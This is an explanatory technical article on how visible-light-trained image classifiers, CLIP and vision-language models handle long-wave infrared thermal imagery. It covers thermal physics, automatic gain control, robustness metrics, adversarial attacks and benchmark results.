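# Robustness of image classifiers on long-wave infrared imagery

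## What does a long-wave infrared camera record, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "person". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on visible-light photographs, which are abundant on the web. But many cameras on cars, drones and surveillance masts are thermal cameras, which record emitted heat. Large collections of labelled thermal images do not exist, so engineers usually take a network trained on photographs and apply it to thermal images, with or without further training. Robustness is the degree to which such a network stays accurate when its input differs from its training data, for example because of a new sensor, bad weather or someone deliberately altering the image.

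Thermal cameras mostly detect long-wave infrared (LWIR) radiation, which has wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres (millionths of a metre), compared with about 0.55 micrometres for green light. LWIR and visible light reach the camera by different routes.

### Emitted heat and reflected light

Every object above absolute zero emits radiation, and a warmer object emits more of it, at shorter wavelengths. Wien's law gives the wavelength at which an ideal emitter radiates most strongly:

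λ = 2,897.756 / T

Here λ is in micrometres and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement*, a review by Pan, Mo and colleagues (2025), gives the constant. For a surface at 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the peak is at 9.7 micrometres, well inside the LWIR band. For the surface of the Sun, at about 5,780 K, it is at 0.5 micrometres, in visible light.

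Research papers often use "infrared" for two other bands as well as LWIR. Mid-wave cameras typically cover 3 to 5 micrometres. By Wien's law, surfaces between about 310 and 690 °C have their peak emission in this band, which makes it good for imaging engine exhausts and flames, although cooler objects also emit some mid-wave radiation. Near-infrared (NIR) lies just beyond red light, at about 0.75 to 1.4 micrometres. Only objects above 2,000 K have their peak emission there, and a person or a parked car emits practically nothing in this band. Like an ordinary camera, a NIR camera therefore records reflected sunlight or lamplight, including shadows and many surface patterns, so results from NIR images may not hold for LWIR.

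A thermal camera records mainly emitted rather than reflected radiation. It therefore works independently of lighting, as Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) point out in *WiSE-OD*, which makes it suitable for night-time surveillance and driving. For the same reason, it misses much of what a photograph shows. A black shirt and a white shirt at the same temperature look almost alike, and a printed logo tends to vanish.

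The scene itself also has low contrast. The total radiation from an ideal emitter grows with the fourth power of its temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law), so a surface at 310 K emits only about 14% more than one at 300 K. By comparison, white paper reflects many times more visible light than black ink.

Temperature is not the only thing that sets the signal. Pan and colleagues and Sova and Kolaříková (2025), in *Thermography Equation*, write the radiation that reaches the camera in essentially the same form:

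L = τ · ( e · B(Tₒ) + (1 − e) · B(Tₛ) ) + (1 − τ) · B(Tₐ)

B(T) is the radiation of an ideal emitter, a "blackbody", at temperature T. The subscripts stand for the object, its surroundings and the air.

The first term, e · B(Tₒ), is the object's own emission. The emissivity e, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the ratio of the surface's emission to that of a blackbody at the same temperature. It is close to 1 for asphalt and about 0.02 for polished silver.

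The second term, (1 − e) · B(Tₛ), is heat from the surroundings that the surface reflects. An opaque surface reflects whatever fraction it does not emit, so a person standing in front of a polished metal sheet can see their own warm outline in the thermal image. The effect can be estimated for a kettle of water at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, using the fourth-power law as an approximation and ignoring the air. With a matt painted surface (e = 0.95), the kettle appears as bright as a blackbody at about 87 °C. With a polished steel surface (e = 0.1), it appears as bright as one at about 29 °C. A classifier can therefore receive very different images of two kettles with the same shape and temperature.

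Pan and colleagues list roughness, oxidation, temperature, wavelength and viewing direction among the things that change a material's emissivity. They advise users measuring surfaces with an emissivity below 0.9 to stay within 30 degrees of the perpendicular. But *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (Das, Matthies and Daftry, 2020) cites measurements in which emissivity stayed nearly constant up to at least 45 degrees for almost all surfaces of practical interest. The two positions are compatible because temperature measurement requires absolute accuracy, while a vision system mostly needs an object to look the same from one frame to the next.

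The factor τ is the transmittance of the air, the share of radiation that passes through it. Water vapour and carbon dioxide do most of the absorbing. Carbon dioxide absorbs strongly at 4.3 micrometres, inside the mid-wave band, and at 15 micrometres, just beyond the long-wave band. The last term, (1 − τ) · B(Tₐ), is the radiation emitted by the air itself, since air that absorbs heat radiation also emits it. *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023) uses the same relation and treats transmittance as a function of distance. As an object recedes, τ shrinks and the object's apparent temperature approaches that of the air.

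Sova and Kolaříková object that this familiar equation is incomplete because it omits a geometric factor that links the surface to the area of a single pixel. The omission matters when measuring temperature in degrees, but much less for a classifier, because a factor that scales every pixel equally disappears when the camera rescales the image.

### From radiation to an 8-bit image

In the common uncooled type of long-wave infrared camera, each pixel is a microbolometer, a tiny resistor whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. The lens focuses radiation from the scene onto these resistors, and a difference of 1 °C in the scene produces a difference of only about 0.03 °C at the sensor. Circuitry converts the change in resistance into a number. According to *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames* (2023), this number is proportional to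 the incoming power, but in low-cost cameras the resistance also shifts with the temperature of the camera's environment.

The camera is warm, so its sensor also records radiation from the camera itself. *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) adds radiation from the optics and internal components to the terms above, including heat from the camera that the lens reflects back onto the sensor (the "narcissus effect"). *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021) describes the result as a gain and an offset that vary across the image and change slowly as the camera warms.

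Individual microbolometers also respond differently to the same heat. Manufacturers therefore apply a non-uniformity correction, which adjusts the gain and offset of each pixel. Without it, streaks run across the picture. Some unevenness remains after the correction, and Das and colleagues model the slow, large-scale part of it with one offset per pixel. They report that no separate gain is needed.

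At this point the jacket is a raw value of 14 or 16 bits, which allows 16,384 or 65,536 levels. Displays and most vision models expect 8 bits, or 256 levels. Automatic gain control (AGC) is the step that compresses one into the other, and of all the steps in the camera it is the one that most changes what a classifier receives. In its simplest form, which Das and colleagues use as their model, the camera finds the lowest and highest values in each frame and stretches the range between them:

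new value = (raw value − frame minimum) / (frame maximum − frame minimum)

Multiplying by 255 then gives the grey level. Suppose the scene runs from 10 to 30 °C, the jacket is at 20 °C and, for simplicity, raw values rise in proportion to temperature. The jacket gets a new value of 0.5, or grey level 128. A car then enters the scene with its exhaust pipe at 90 °C. The raw values of the jacket and the pedestrian's face stay the same, but the jacket falls to 0.125, or grey level 32, and the face, at 30 °C, falls from grey level 255 to 64. The contrast between them shrinks to a quarter of what it was.

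Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Chameleon*, compare several other mappings, including a stretch that ignores the top and bottom 1% of pixels, histogram equalisation (which gives crowded brightness ranges more grey levels) and a method that adapts the range to each part of the image. They note that the right choice has so far depended on the scene and the task, so users needed to know both. Camera makers keep their AGC methods proprietary. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, found that the stretching had left comb-like spikes in the brightness histograms of real thermal images. They also found clearly different brightness distributions from one real dataset to another. The pixel values in an 8-bit thermal image therefore depend on the camera maker's software as well as on the scene.

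The look of the image also depends on two display settings, polarity and colour palette. Polarity determines whether hot objects appear bright ("white-hot") or dark ("black-hot"). To switch between them, the camera replaces each grey level v with 255 − v. This preserves the information, but a model that has learned what faces look like in one polarity receives the equivalent of a photographic negative in the other. Physical contrast can also reverse, when an object that was warmer than its background by day becomes cooler than it at night. A colour palette assigns a colour to each grey level, such as yellow for warm areas and purple for cool ones, which helps people read the image but adds no measurement.

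A model trained on visible-light images expects three channels (red, green and blue), while a thermal camera delivers one. Researchers usually copy the single channel three times, as Lee and colleagues did for most of their comparisons so that they could start from networks trained on photographs. Liiv and colleagues also copied the channel, then normalised each copy with the mean and standard deviation of the corresponding channel in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before passing the images through a network trained on visible-light images. These values differ by channel, so a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.07 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.42 in blue. The network therefore receives an image with the statistics of a grey photograph, and the differences between its channels carry no information.

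### Accuracy under shifts, corruptions and attacks

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Moving from photographs to thermal images is a large shift, and moving between two thermal cameras with different automatic gain control (AGC) is another. Researchers often call test data "in-domain" if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and "out-of-domain" if it doesn't.

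The baseline for every comparison is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. If the model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, its clean accuracy is 80%. Clean accuracy depends on the test set, so a model can have high accuracy on photographs and low accuracy on thermal images.

Common corruptions are distortions, such as noise, blur, fog or loss of contrast, that are not designed to target a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard set for photographs, with five levels of severity for each corruption. Corruption robustness is a model's accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over the set. Medeiros and colleagues applied 14 of these corruptions to two thermal datasets, LLVIP (surveillance images of pedestrians) and FLIR (images from a camera on a car). They used the highest severity for LLVIP but recommend no more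 than level 2 for FLIR, whose images had already lost quality to compression, so corruption scores from the two are not directly comparable. Because the corruptions were designed for photographs, some imitate real faults in a thermal camera better than others. Sensor noise and motion blur carry over reasonably well, but a photographic overlay of frost crystals does not look like ice on a thermal lens.

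An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, to make the model err. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). Under the most common rule, the L-infinity norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. For photographs, ε is typically 8/255, or eight grey levels out of 255, which is hard for a person to notice. On a thermal image, the same eight levels can represent a fraction of a degree or several degrees, depending on the AGC range. Some attacks instead change a small patch by any amount and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

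The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also fools the target model.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It needs the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label y. The attacker starts from the original image x, usually with a little random noise inside the budget, and repeats one update:

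xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₜ), y ) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the step size α sets how far the pixel moves. The projection Π then brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the ε limit after four steps. The attacker can target a particular wrong label by replacing y with that label and subtracting the step instead of adding it.

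If PGD is allowed to change the three copied channels of a thermal image separately, it can create tints that no single-channel camera could produce. An attack that must keep the channels equal has fewer options, so the two versions measure robustness to different threats.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack, with more steps or more random starts, may succeed where a weaker one failed. The attack success rate is often not 100% minus robust accuracy, because it may be calculated over only some of the images. Suppose the model above, which classified 800 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack, classifies only 200 of those correctly afterwards. Robust accuracy is then 20%. The success rate is 75% (600 of 800) if it counts only images that the model classified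 correctly before the attack, but 80% (800 of 1,000) if it also counts the 200 that were already wrong. The two success rates can differ much more on thermal images, where a visible-trained model may have low clean accuracy.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each training step the developer runs an attack, usually PGD, against the current state of the model, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Formally, training seeks

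min over θ of the average of ( max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary learning. The attack has to run again for every batch of images because changes that fooled the model earlier in training may no longer work. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The resulting protection covers the budget and kind of images used in training, but the formula does not guarantee it for images from a different sensor.

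### CLIP and object detectors

Some of the evidence on thermal images comes from models that do not learn a fixed list of labels. The most widely used is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for text. The networks were trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and learned to give matching images and captions similar embeddings and mismatched ones dissimilar embeddings.

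To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding u and each text embedding vₖ:

sₖ = (u · vₖ) / (‖u‖ ‖vₖ‖)

CLIP assigns the image to the class with the highest similarity. The raw similarities tend to be close together, so CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor of about 100 before converting them to probabilities. A gap of 0.03 between two classes then becomes odds of about 20 to 1. Researchers call this procedure zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. The wording of the sentences affects the result, so "a thermal image of a dog" may give a different prediction from "a photo of a dog". Medeiros and colleagues use "zero-shot" differently, for detectors trained on photographs and run unchanged on thermal images, with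 no text involved.

A detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must find every object in a scene and draw a box around each one, as well as name it. Researchers judge a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A small position error can lower the IoU sharply when the object is small. If the true box around a distant drone is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but two pixels to one side, the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.50 but as a miss at 0.75.

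Average precision (AP) summarises performance at one IoU threshold. The evaluator ranks the detections by confidence, then moves down the list, calculating precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each point. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.50. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes and, in its stricter form, also over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The choice of thresholds changes the score considerably. One small detector that Liiv and colleagues trained on 100 real thermal images of drones had an mAP of 94.2% at the 0.50 threshold and 62.0% over the full range.

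AP can fall because a detector misses objects, misplaces boxes or confuses classes. A classifier can make only the last of these errors, so detector results are indirect evidence about classifiers. An average over corruptions can also combine very different scores. On LLVIP, one detector that Medeiros and colleagues had fine-tuned on thermal images scored an AP50 of about 94 on clean images and 56 on average over the 14 corruptions. It scored 92 under elastic distortion, which warps the image slightly, and zero under reduced contrast.

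## How well do models trained on visible light recognise objects in thermal images?

CLIP can classify thermal images without retraining, so its accuracy on them directly measures how much a model trained on photographs already recognises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TMT*, used ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, as the baseline for a method of adapting CLIP to infrared. Its accuracy averaged 52.33% across eight thermal datasets and 42.48% across the four that formed the main part of the test.

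### Zero-shot accuracy on eight datasets

Researchers built most of these datasets for detection, so they have boxes around objects and no single label per image. To turn them into classification tests, Wang and colleagues cut out the contents of each annotated box and used the box's label as the correct answer. For MFNet and PST900, which have labels for individual pixels, they formed the examples from the labelled regions.

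CLIP therefore receives a picture of one object and only has to name it, but the crops can be very small. This version of CLIP needs an input of 224 by 224 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may cover only 20 by 50. Enlarging that crop spreads the information in 1,000 pixels over about 50,000.

Kimi-K2.5, a multimodal language model, generated three groups of text prompts for each dataset. Each prompt combines a class name with a description of how the object looks in infrared, such as its silhouette or its contrast with the background. The researchers scored every model with the same three groups and averaged the results. They note that this reduces the dependence on one wording but does not show that generated prompts work better than a fixed template. On one dataset, which of two adapted models ranked higher depended on the group of prompts.

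The four main datasets are SMOD and MFNet (road scenes), JU-VNT-T (indoor objects) and PST900 (underground scenes recorded by robots). The paper calls them "source-disjoint" because none of them contributed to the training data for its adapted models, about 70,000 pairs of infrared and visible images from the IR500K collection. The other four datasets, M3FD, two releases of FLIR, and LLVIP, come from the same sources as parts of IR500K, although their test images were kept out of training. An adapted model could do well on them because it has learned from similar scenes and the same cameras.

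Unadapted CLIP never trained on IR500K, so that risk does not apply to it. Its two averages imply a mean of about 62% on the four overlapping datasets, 20 points higher than on the source-disjoint ones. The overlapping datasets must be easier for it, perhaps because they have fewer classes or larger objects.

Results for individual datasets vary much more than the averages. The table shows these results for DIVA and un²CLIP, two refinements of CLIP that use feedback from an image generator to make its image encoder more sensitive to visual detail. Neither was trained on infrared images, and DIVA's averages are within 0.1 points of CLIP's. The table also includes two models with a dedicated thermal branch. LanguageBind aligns several kinds of data, including infrared, with text, while ImageBind aligns them with images.

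| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Scenes | DIVA | un²CLIP | LanguageBind | ImageBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOD | Roads | 60.07 | 57.87 | 56.30 | 25.73 |
| JU-VNT-T | Indoor objects | 43.73 | 32.63 | 47.90 | 4.17 |
| MFNet | Roads | 34.08 | 35.66 | 38.59 | 6.07 |
| PST900 | Underground | 32.27 | 34.19 | 36.98 | 27.04 |
| M3FD | Mixed outdoor | 61.77 | 54.87 | 67.10 | 5.74 |
| FLIRv1 | Roads | 71.77 | 80.20 | 77.27 | 6.27 |
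| FLIRv2 | Roads | 30.33 | 35.70 | 45.20 | 1.10 |
| LLVIP | Surveillance | 85.20 | 79.83 | 83.23 | 72.86 |
| Average of first four | | 42.54 | 40.09 | 44.94 | 15.75 |
| Average of all eight | | 52.40 | 51.37 | 56.57 | 18.62 |

DIVA's accuracy falls from 72% on the first release of FLIR to 30% on the second, although both show roads through thermal cameras from the same company. The second release divides vehicles and roadside objects into finer classes, which probably accounts for much of the drop. The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the number of classes. PST900 has four classes of labelled object, so guessing would give about 25%, and the two CLIP refinements score less than 10 points above that. LLVIP labels only pedestrians, so the task there is probably to tell a person from background, and guessing could reach about 50%. A score of 85% on LLVIP is therefore less impressive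 than it looks beside the scores on the other datasets.

LanguageBind, which was trained on infrared images and text, is only 2.5 points ahead of unadapted CLIP on the source-disjoint datasets and 4.2 points ahead on all eight. Its developers, using a different test procedure, had reported scores about 3 to 6 points higher on three of the datasets: 82.90% on FLIRv1, 48.00% on FLIRv2 and 87.20% on LLVIP. Differences of that size between papers are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

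The released version of ImageBind scored 72.86% on LLVIP but between 1.10% and 27.04% on the other seven datasets. Its developers had trained the thermal branch on pairs of images from LLVIP, so testing it only on that dataset would overstate how well it handles thermal images.

Wang and colleagues caution that narrow training data may not fully explain ImageBind's low scores, because ImageBind also differs from the other models in its network and image preprocessing. Some of its scores are lower than random guessing would produce. Choosing at random among the 15 categories in FLIR's annotations would give 6.7%, six times ImageBind's score on FLIRv2. A model that far below chance is making systematic errors, such as assigning most images to a rare class. A mismatch in preprocessing or prompts could contribute to these errors.

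The researchers also trained a control model, starting from CLIP. They aligned each infrared image with its visible partner, as ImageBind does, but used the broader IR500K pairs. This model averaged 51.11% on the eight datasets and had no comparable collapse. The alignment principle itself therefore does not cause the failure, though this comparison does not separate the effect of the broader data from that of the different starting network.

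### What does the change of sensor cost?

Measuring how much accuracy CLIP loses on thermal images requires a matched control, in which the model, objects and prompts stay the same and only the sensor changes. An accuracy of 42% on thermal crops is not enough by itself, because small crops, ambiguous classes and poor prompts would lower CLIP's score on photographs too. If CLIP scored 45% on visible-light crops of the same objects, the drop due to the sensor would be 3 points, but if it scored 80%, the drop would be 38 points.

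Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. They used NACLIP, which turns CLIP's image encoder into a segmentation model without further training. They measured performance by intersection over union, calculated on the area of each class instead of on boxes and averaged over the classes (mIoU).

| Dataset | Visible images, mIoU (%) | Infrared images, mIoU (%) | Difference (points) |
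|---|---|---|---|
| CART (aerial scenes) | 25.66 | 16.06 | 9.60 |
| SemanticRT | 20.60 | 15.16 | 5.44 |

Scores on infrared images are 37% lower than on visible-light images on CART and 26% lower on SemanticRT. These are rough estimates, because the paper names unadapted CLIP as the encoder for the infrared scores but does not name the encoder for the visible-light scores, which is presumably also CLIP. The visible-light scores are also very low. The pipeline fails on most of the task even on visible-light images, which leaves less room for a drop.

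The prompts may shrink the measured gap further. They describe how each class looks in infrared, so if the visible images were tested with the same prompts, the control was at a disadvantage. Photographs taken in poor light are also a weak standard of comparison. The true gap for a well-lit scene with suitable prompts could therefore be larger than these figures suggest. Neither percentage can be applied to classification, because segmentation depends on exact boundaries, which thermal images often blur.

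Face matching is a different task, but it allows a cleaner comparison between wavelength bands. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tests whether a model can tell that a visible photograph and an image from another sensor show the same person. One of the models is EdgeFace, a face recogniser trained only on visible photographs. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the model accepts wrong pairs as often as it rejects correct ones, and is 50% for guessing.

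On a dataset of 51 people, EdgeFace's equal error rate was 0.00% for near-infrared images, 0.70% for short-wave infrared, which is a little further from visible light, and 22.50% for thermal images. On a second dataset, taken with a long-wave camera, its rate was 22.80%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose image-and-text model, had equal error rates on the first dataset of 2.90% for near-infrared, 12.10% for short-wave infrared and 28.80% for thermal. At a stricter setting that accepts 1% of non-matching pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 85.7% of the matching near-infrared pairs but only 4.0% of the matching thermal ones.

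A face recogniser trained on visible light performs almost as well on near-infrared images but much worse on thermal images, as one would expect, since near-infrared images record mostly reflected radiation, like visible ones, while thermal images record mostly emitted radiation. The size of the thermal drop is a poor guide to object recognition, because telling two people apart requires fine facial detail, while a face can be recognised as a face even when blurred.

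### Matching thermal images to captions and photographs

Retrieval also tests how well a model trained on visible light recognises what is in a thermal image. The model ranks candidates, such as captions, by their similarity to the image. Recall@1 (R@1) is the share of cases in which the correct candidate ranks first.

CLIP did extremely badly in one test on thermal images. In *T-CLIP*, Qazi, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ran it on 2,252 captioned thermal images from KAIST, a dataset recorded from a moving car, and measured an R@1 of 0.003. This means CLIP ranked the correct match first about seven times, where guessing would be expected to do so once. They attribute the failure to a "thermal perception gap". In their view, CLIP can recognise objects by their contours but is largely insensitive to heat, so it cannot tell a car with a running engine from a cold parked one.

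The captions may account for part of the result. KAIST has no captions, so the researchers generated them with Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, another model that handles images and text. They gave it the visible photograph of each scene, not the thermal image, and prompted it to infer what would be warm or cold. A caption can therefore mention a hot engine in a car whose engine is cold. All the object-level captions mention heat signatures, and neighbouring frames of a drive look much alike, so many captions would fit many images about equally well. Without the same test on the visible photographs, it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the thermal images.

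CLIP similarities are rarely close to 1, even for good matches, so the average cosine similarity of 0.3449 between the images and their correct captions does not by itself show poor alignment, though Qazi and colleagues also present it as evidence of that. Pairs needed a similarity of at least 0.3 to be kept in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, although the scale differs somewhat between versions of CLIP. Retrieval depends on how much more similar an image is to its correct caption than to the wrong ones, which an average over correct pairs does not measure. The adapted model in the same paper had an only slightly higher average similarity, 0.3716, but its R@1 was 26 times as high.

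CLIP did better on captions from IR-TD than on those from KAIST. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 infrared images from IR-TD, whose descriptions Kimi-K2.5 had rewritten as short captions. CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 5.00% of the images, and the correct image first for 10.47% of the captions. Guessing would give 0.1%. The correct caption was among the top 20 for 25.47% of the images. These scores are low, but far enough above chance to show that CLIP extracts a good deal of content from thermal images. The smaller set of candidates explains only part of the improvement over KAIST, so retrieval scores from different caption sets are not directly comparable.

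An older line of research matches thermal images to photographs, with no text involved. *Are Deep Learning Models Pre-trained on RGB Data Good Enough* (Pendota and Channappayya, 2024) compared 15 networks on eight datasets without fine-tuning. For each photograph, the network had to pick out the thermal image of the same scene taken at the same moment. Eight of the networks were standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, and most of the others specialised in recognising places.

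SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier from 2016, was the best network on seven of the eight datasets. Its R@1 ranged from 14.13% on FLIR to 96.38% on RoadScene, a set of street images. ResNet-152, which has about 80 times as many parameters, ranged from 7.47% to 88.24%. ImageBind stayed below 3% on every dataset, including LLVIP, so its weakness on thermal images is not specific to CLIP-style prompts. Some of the low scores reflect the strict scoring, which counted the next frame of the same video as wrong. On FLIR, SqueezeNet ranked the right image in its top five 44.80% of the time.

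Pendota and Channappayya suggest that ImageNet classifiers do well because their 1,000 classes include many of the objects found in street scenes, and that SqueezeNet benefits from keeping its internal feature maps large. A simpler possible explanation is that, for the ImageNet classifiers, they compared whole feature maps, which preserve the position of each feature, while for the other networks they compared the final output vectors. The visible and thermal images in these datasets line up almost pixel for pixel, so a network could match a vertical edge on the left of one image to the same edge in the other without recognising it as a lamp post. High recall here is good evidence that outlines and layout are preserved between visible and thermal images, but weak evidence that a classifier would still name the objects correctly.

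### Recognising objects and reading temperatures

Newer vision-language models can answer written questions about an image, so researchers can test separately whether a model recognises what is in a thermal image and whether it can work out which parts are hotter. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. A classifier needs only the first ability, so a model that fails to read temperatures may still recognise objects.

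*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) contains 1,624 yes-or-no questions about 29 pairs of visible and thermal images, mostly of pipes, machinery and buildings. Half of the questions come with only the visible image and test ordinary skills such as counting or locating objects. The other half come with both images and test skills related to heat, such as identifying the warmest area or judging whether a list of colours runs correctly from cold to hot. Each pair has four questions per skill. One score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and a stricter score counts a skill only if all four answers are right. Guessing gives 50% on the first and 6.25% on the second.

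Of the 19 models, GPT-4o did best on the visible-only questions, with 84.11% of single answers correct. On the questions with thermal images, it got 60.85% right, and its strict score fell from 56.16% to 13.79%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on the thermal questions, with 67.26% correct and a strict score of 17.24%. Four models did not beat guessing by a statistically significant margin on the single thermal questions.

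The questions changed along with the images, so the large drop does not isolate the effect of the sensor. Finding the coldest area or spotting a fault in the insulation may be harder than counting tanks in any kind of image. The thermal questions also do not test recognition from thermal images, because the model could identify every object in the accompanying photograph. Moshtaghi and colleagues argue that ordinary visual skill sets an upper limit on thermal performance. Such skill is probably necessary, but other abilities seem to matter too, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked first on the thermal questions despite being in the lower half on the visible ones.

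*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that better separates recognition from reading temperatures. It evaluated 25 models on about 55,000 questions, and people completed most of the same tasks. The recognition tasks used images from FLIR and LLVIP. The temperature tasks used about 1,000 newly recorded images of 35 volunteers, with a known temperature at every pixel, and the models saw a colour scale beside each image. The table gives results for InternVL 3, one of the stronger models with public parameters, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has scores only for the temperature tasks.

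| Task | Guessing | InternVL 3 (38B) | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell thermal from visible images, FLIR (accuracy) | 50% | 99% | – | 97% |
| Count people, FLIR (mean error) | – | 2.93 | – | 1.73 |
| Count people, LLVIP (mean error) | – | 0.48 | – | 0.30 |
| Compare body temperatures of two people (accuracy) | 50% | 48% | 74% | 84% |
| Order one person's body parts by temperature (accuracy) | 16.7% | 41% | 61% | 54% |
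| Estimate temperature at a marked point (mean error) | – | 3.63 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.73 °C |
| Estimate temperature of a body part (mean error) | – | 1.51 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.04 °C |

Most recent models could tell a thermal image from a photograph almost perfectly, although changing the colour palette confused some of them. This is a weak test of recognition, since a model can answer from the overall look of the image. Counting people is a better test because the model has to find each one. InternVL 3 was off by about 0.5 people per image on LLVIP, compared with 0.3 for the human annotators. On FLIR, where more people appear and often overlap, it was off by almost three.

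Some of the counting error probably has nothing to do with infrared. SAM-3, a segmentation model from Meta with under a billion parameters, had a mean error of 2.07 on FLIR, lower than any of the vision-language models without thermal fine-tuning, so the people in the images were easier to find than the larger models' counts suggest. Vision-language models also miscount crowds in ordinary photographs, and the test doesn't measure how much worse they do on thermal images because it has no visible-light version.

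InternVL 3 did no better than guessing when it had to decide which of two people was warmer at a given body part, such as the forehead. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on this task, below the human score of 84%. But both models beat the human annotators at estimating the temperature of a body part.

ChartGemma, a small model designed for reading charts, was at chance in telling thermal images from photographs. Yet when Shrivastava and colleagues photographed people from 2, 6 and 10 feet, its temperature estimates were off by only 1.0 to 1.2 °C, about as accurate as those of the human annotators. This may be because body parts all have similar temperatures, so a model can get close without reading the image. The researchers found that some models ignored the image and gave a standard value such as 37 °C. A low average error is therefore not enough to show that a model reads temperatures. Comparing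 the temperatures of two people is a better test because a model can't do it by giving a standard value.

Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash are the newest models in any of these tests, and more recent frontier models may do considerably better. Gemini 3 Pro was 74% accurate at comparing two people, up from 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its mean temperature error at a marked point was 1.86 °C, down from 3.26 °C. The recognition scores in *ThermEval* come from older and mostly smaller models, so they are a poor guide to how well current frontier models recognise objects in thermal images.

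## Why does accuracy fall, and how much can image preparation recover?

A thermal image has no colour, little surface texture, low contrast and soft edges. Bright and dark areas may be swapped compared with a photograph of the same scene, and some patterns have no counterpart in the photograph. Any of these differences could lower the accuracy of a model trained on visible-light images. A few lines of code can stretch contrast or invert brightness, but they cannot recover texture that the camera never recorded.

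### Five differences and the features they disturb

The first layer of an image network typically consists of small filters, which multiply each patch of pixels by a set of weights and add up the products. Some filters respond to colour, for example with positive weights on red and matching negative weights on green. If all three channels hold the same thermal image, the positive and negative products cancel, and the filter's output is nearly the same everywhere. Losing these features seems to matter little for everyday objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues found that four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) from 2012 to 2015 recognised greyscale photographs about as well as the colour originals. The test was easy, because the researchers had picked photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

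The same study is better known for its results on texture. The researchers made images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. When ResNet-50 named one of the two objects, it chose the shape only 22% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes. In a thermal image, a warm person against a cool wall looks much like a white silhouette, so on this evidence thermal images should be hard for such networks.

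Thermal images do lack texture. Morris, Avidan and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics of Infrared Images*, recorded more than 400 scenes with an infrared and a visible camera that shared one view through a beam-splitter. They gave the infrared camera's range as 4 to 12 micrometres, so the images may include some mid-wave radiation. After scaling all images to 320 by 240 pixels, they measured the differences in brightness between neighbouring areas (wavelet coefficients) and fitted a curve to their distribution:

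P(x) ∝ exp( −|x / s|^α )

Here x is a difference in brightness, s sets the scale of the differences and α sets the shape of the curve. A low α means that most neighbouring areas are almost equally bright and a few differ sharply. For outdoor urban scenes, α ranged from 0.27 to 0.46 across three levels of detail in the infrared images, and from 0.46 to 0.76 in the visible ones. Indoors, where temperatures are more even, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.33 in infrared and from 0.43 to 0.51 in visible light. The researchers worked in cool, overcast weather, which suppresses the heat patterns that sun and shadow create, so the outdoor gap may be smaller in sunshine. Strong edges tended to appear in the same places in both kinds of image, and Morris and colleagues conclude that infrared images keep the shapes of objects but lose much of their texture.

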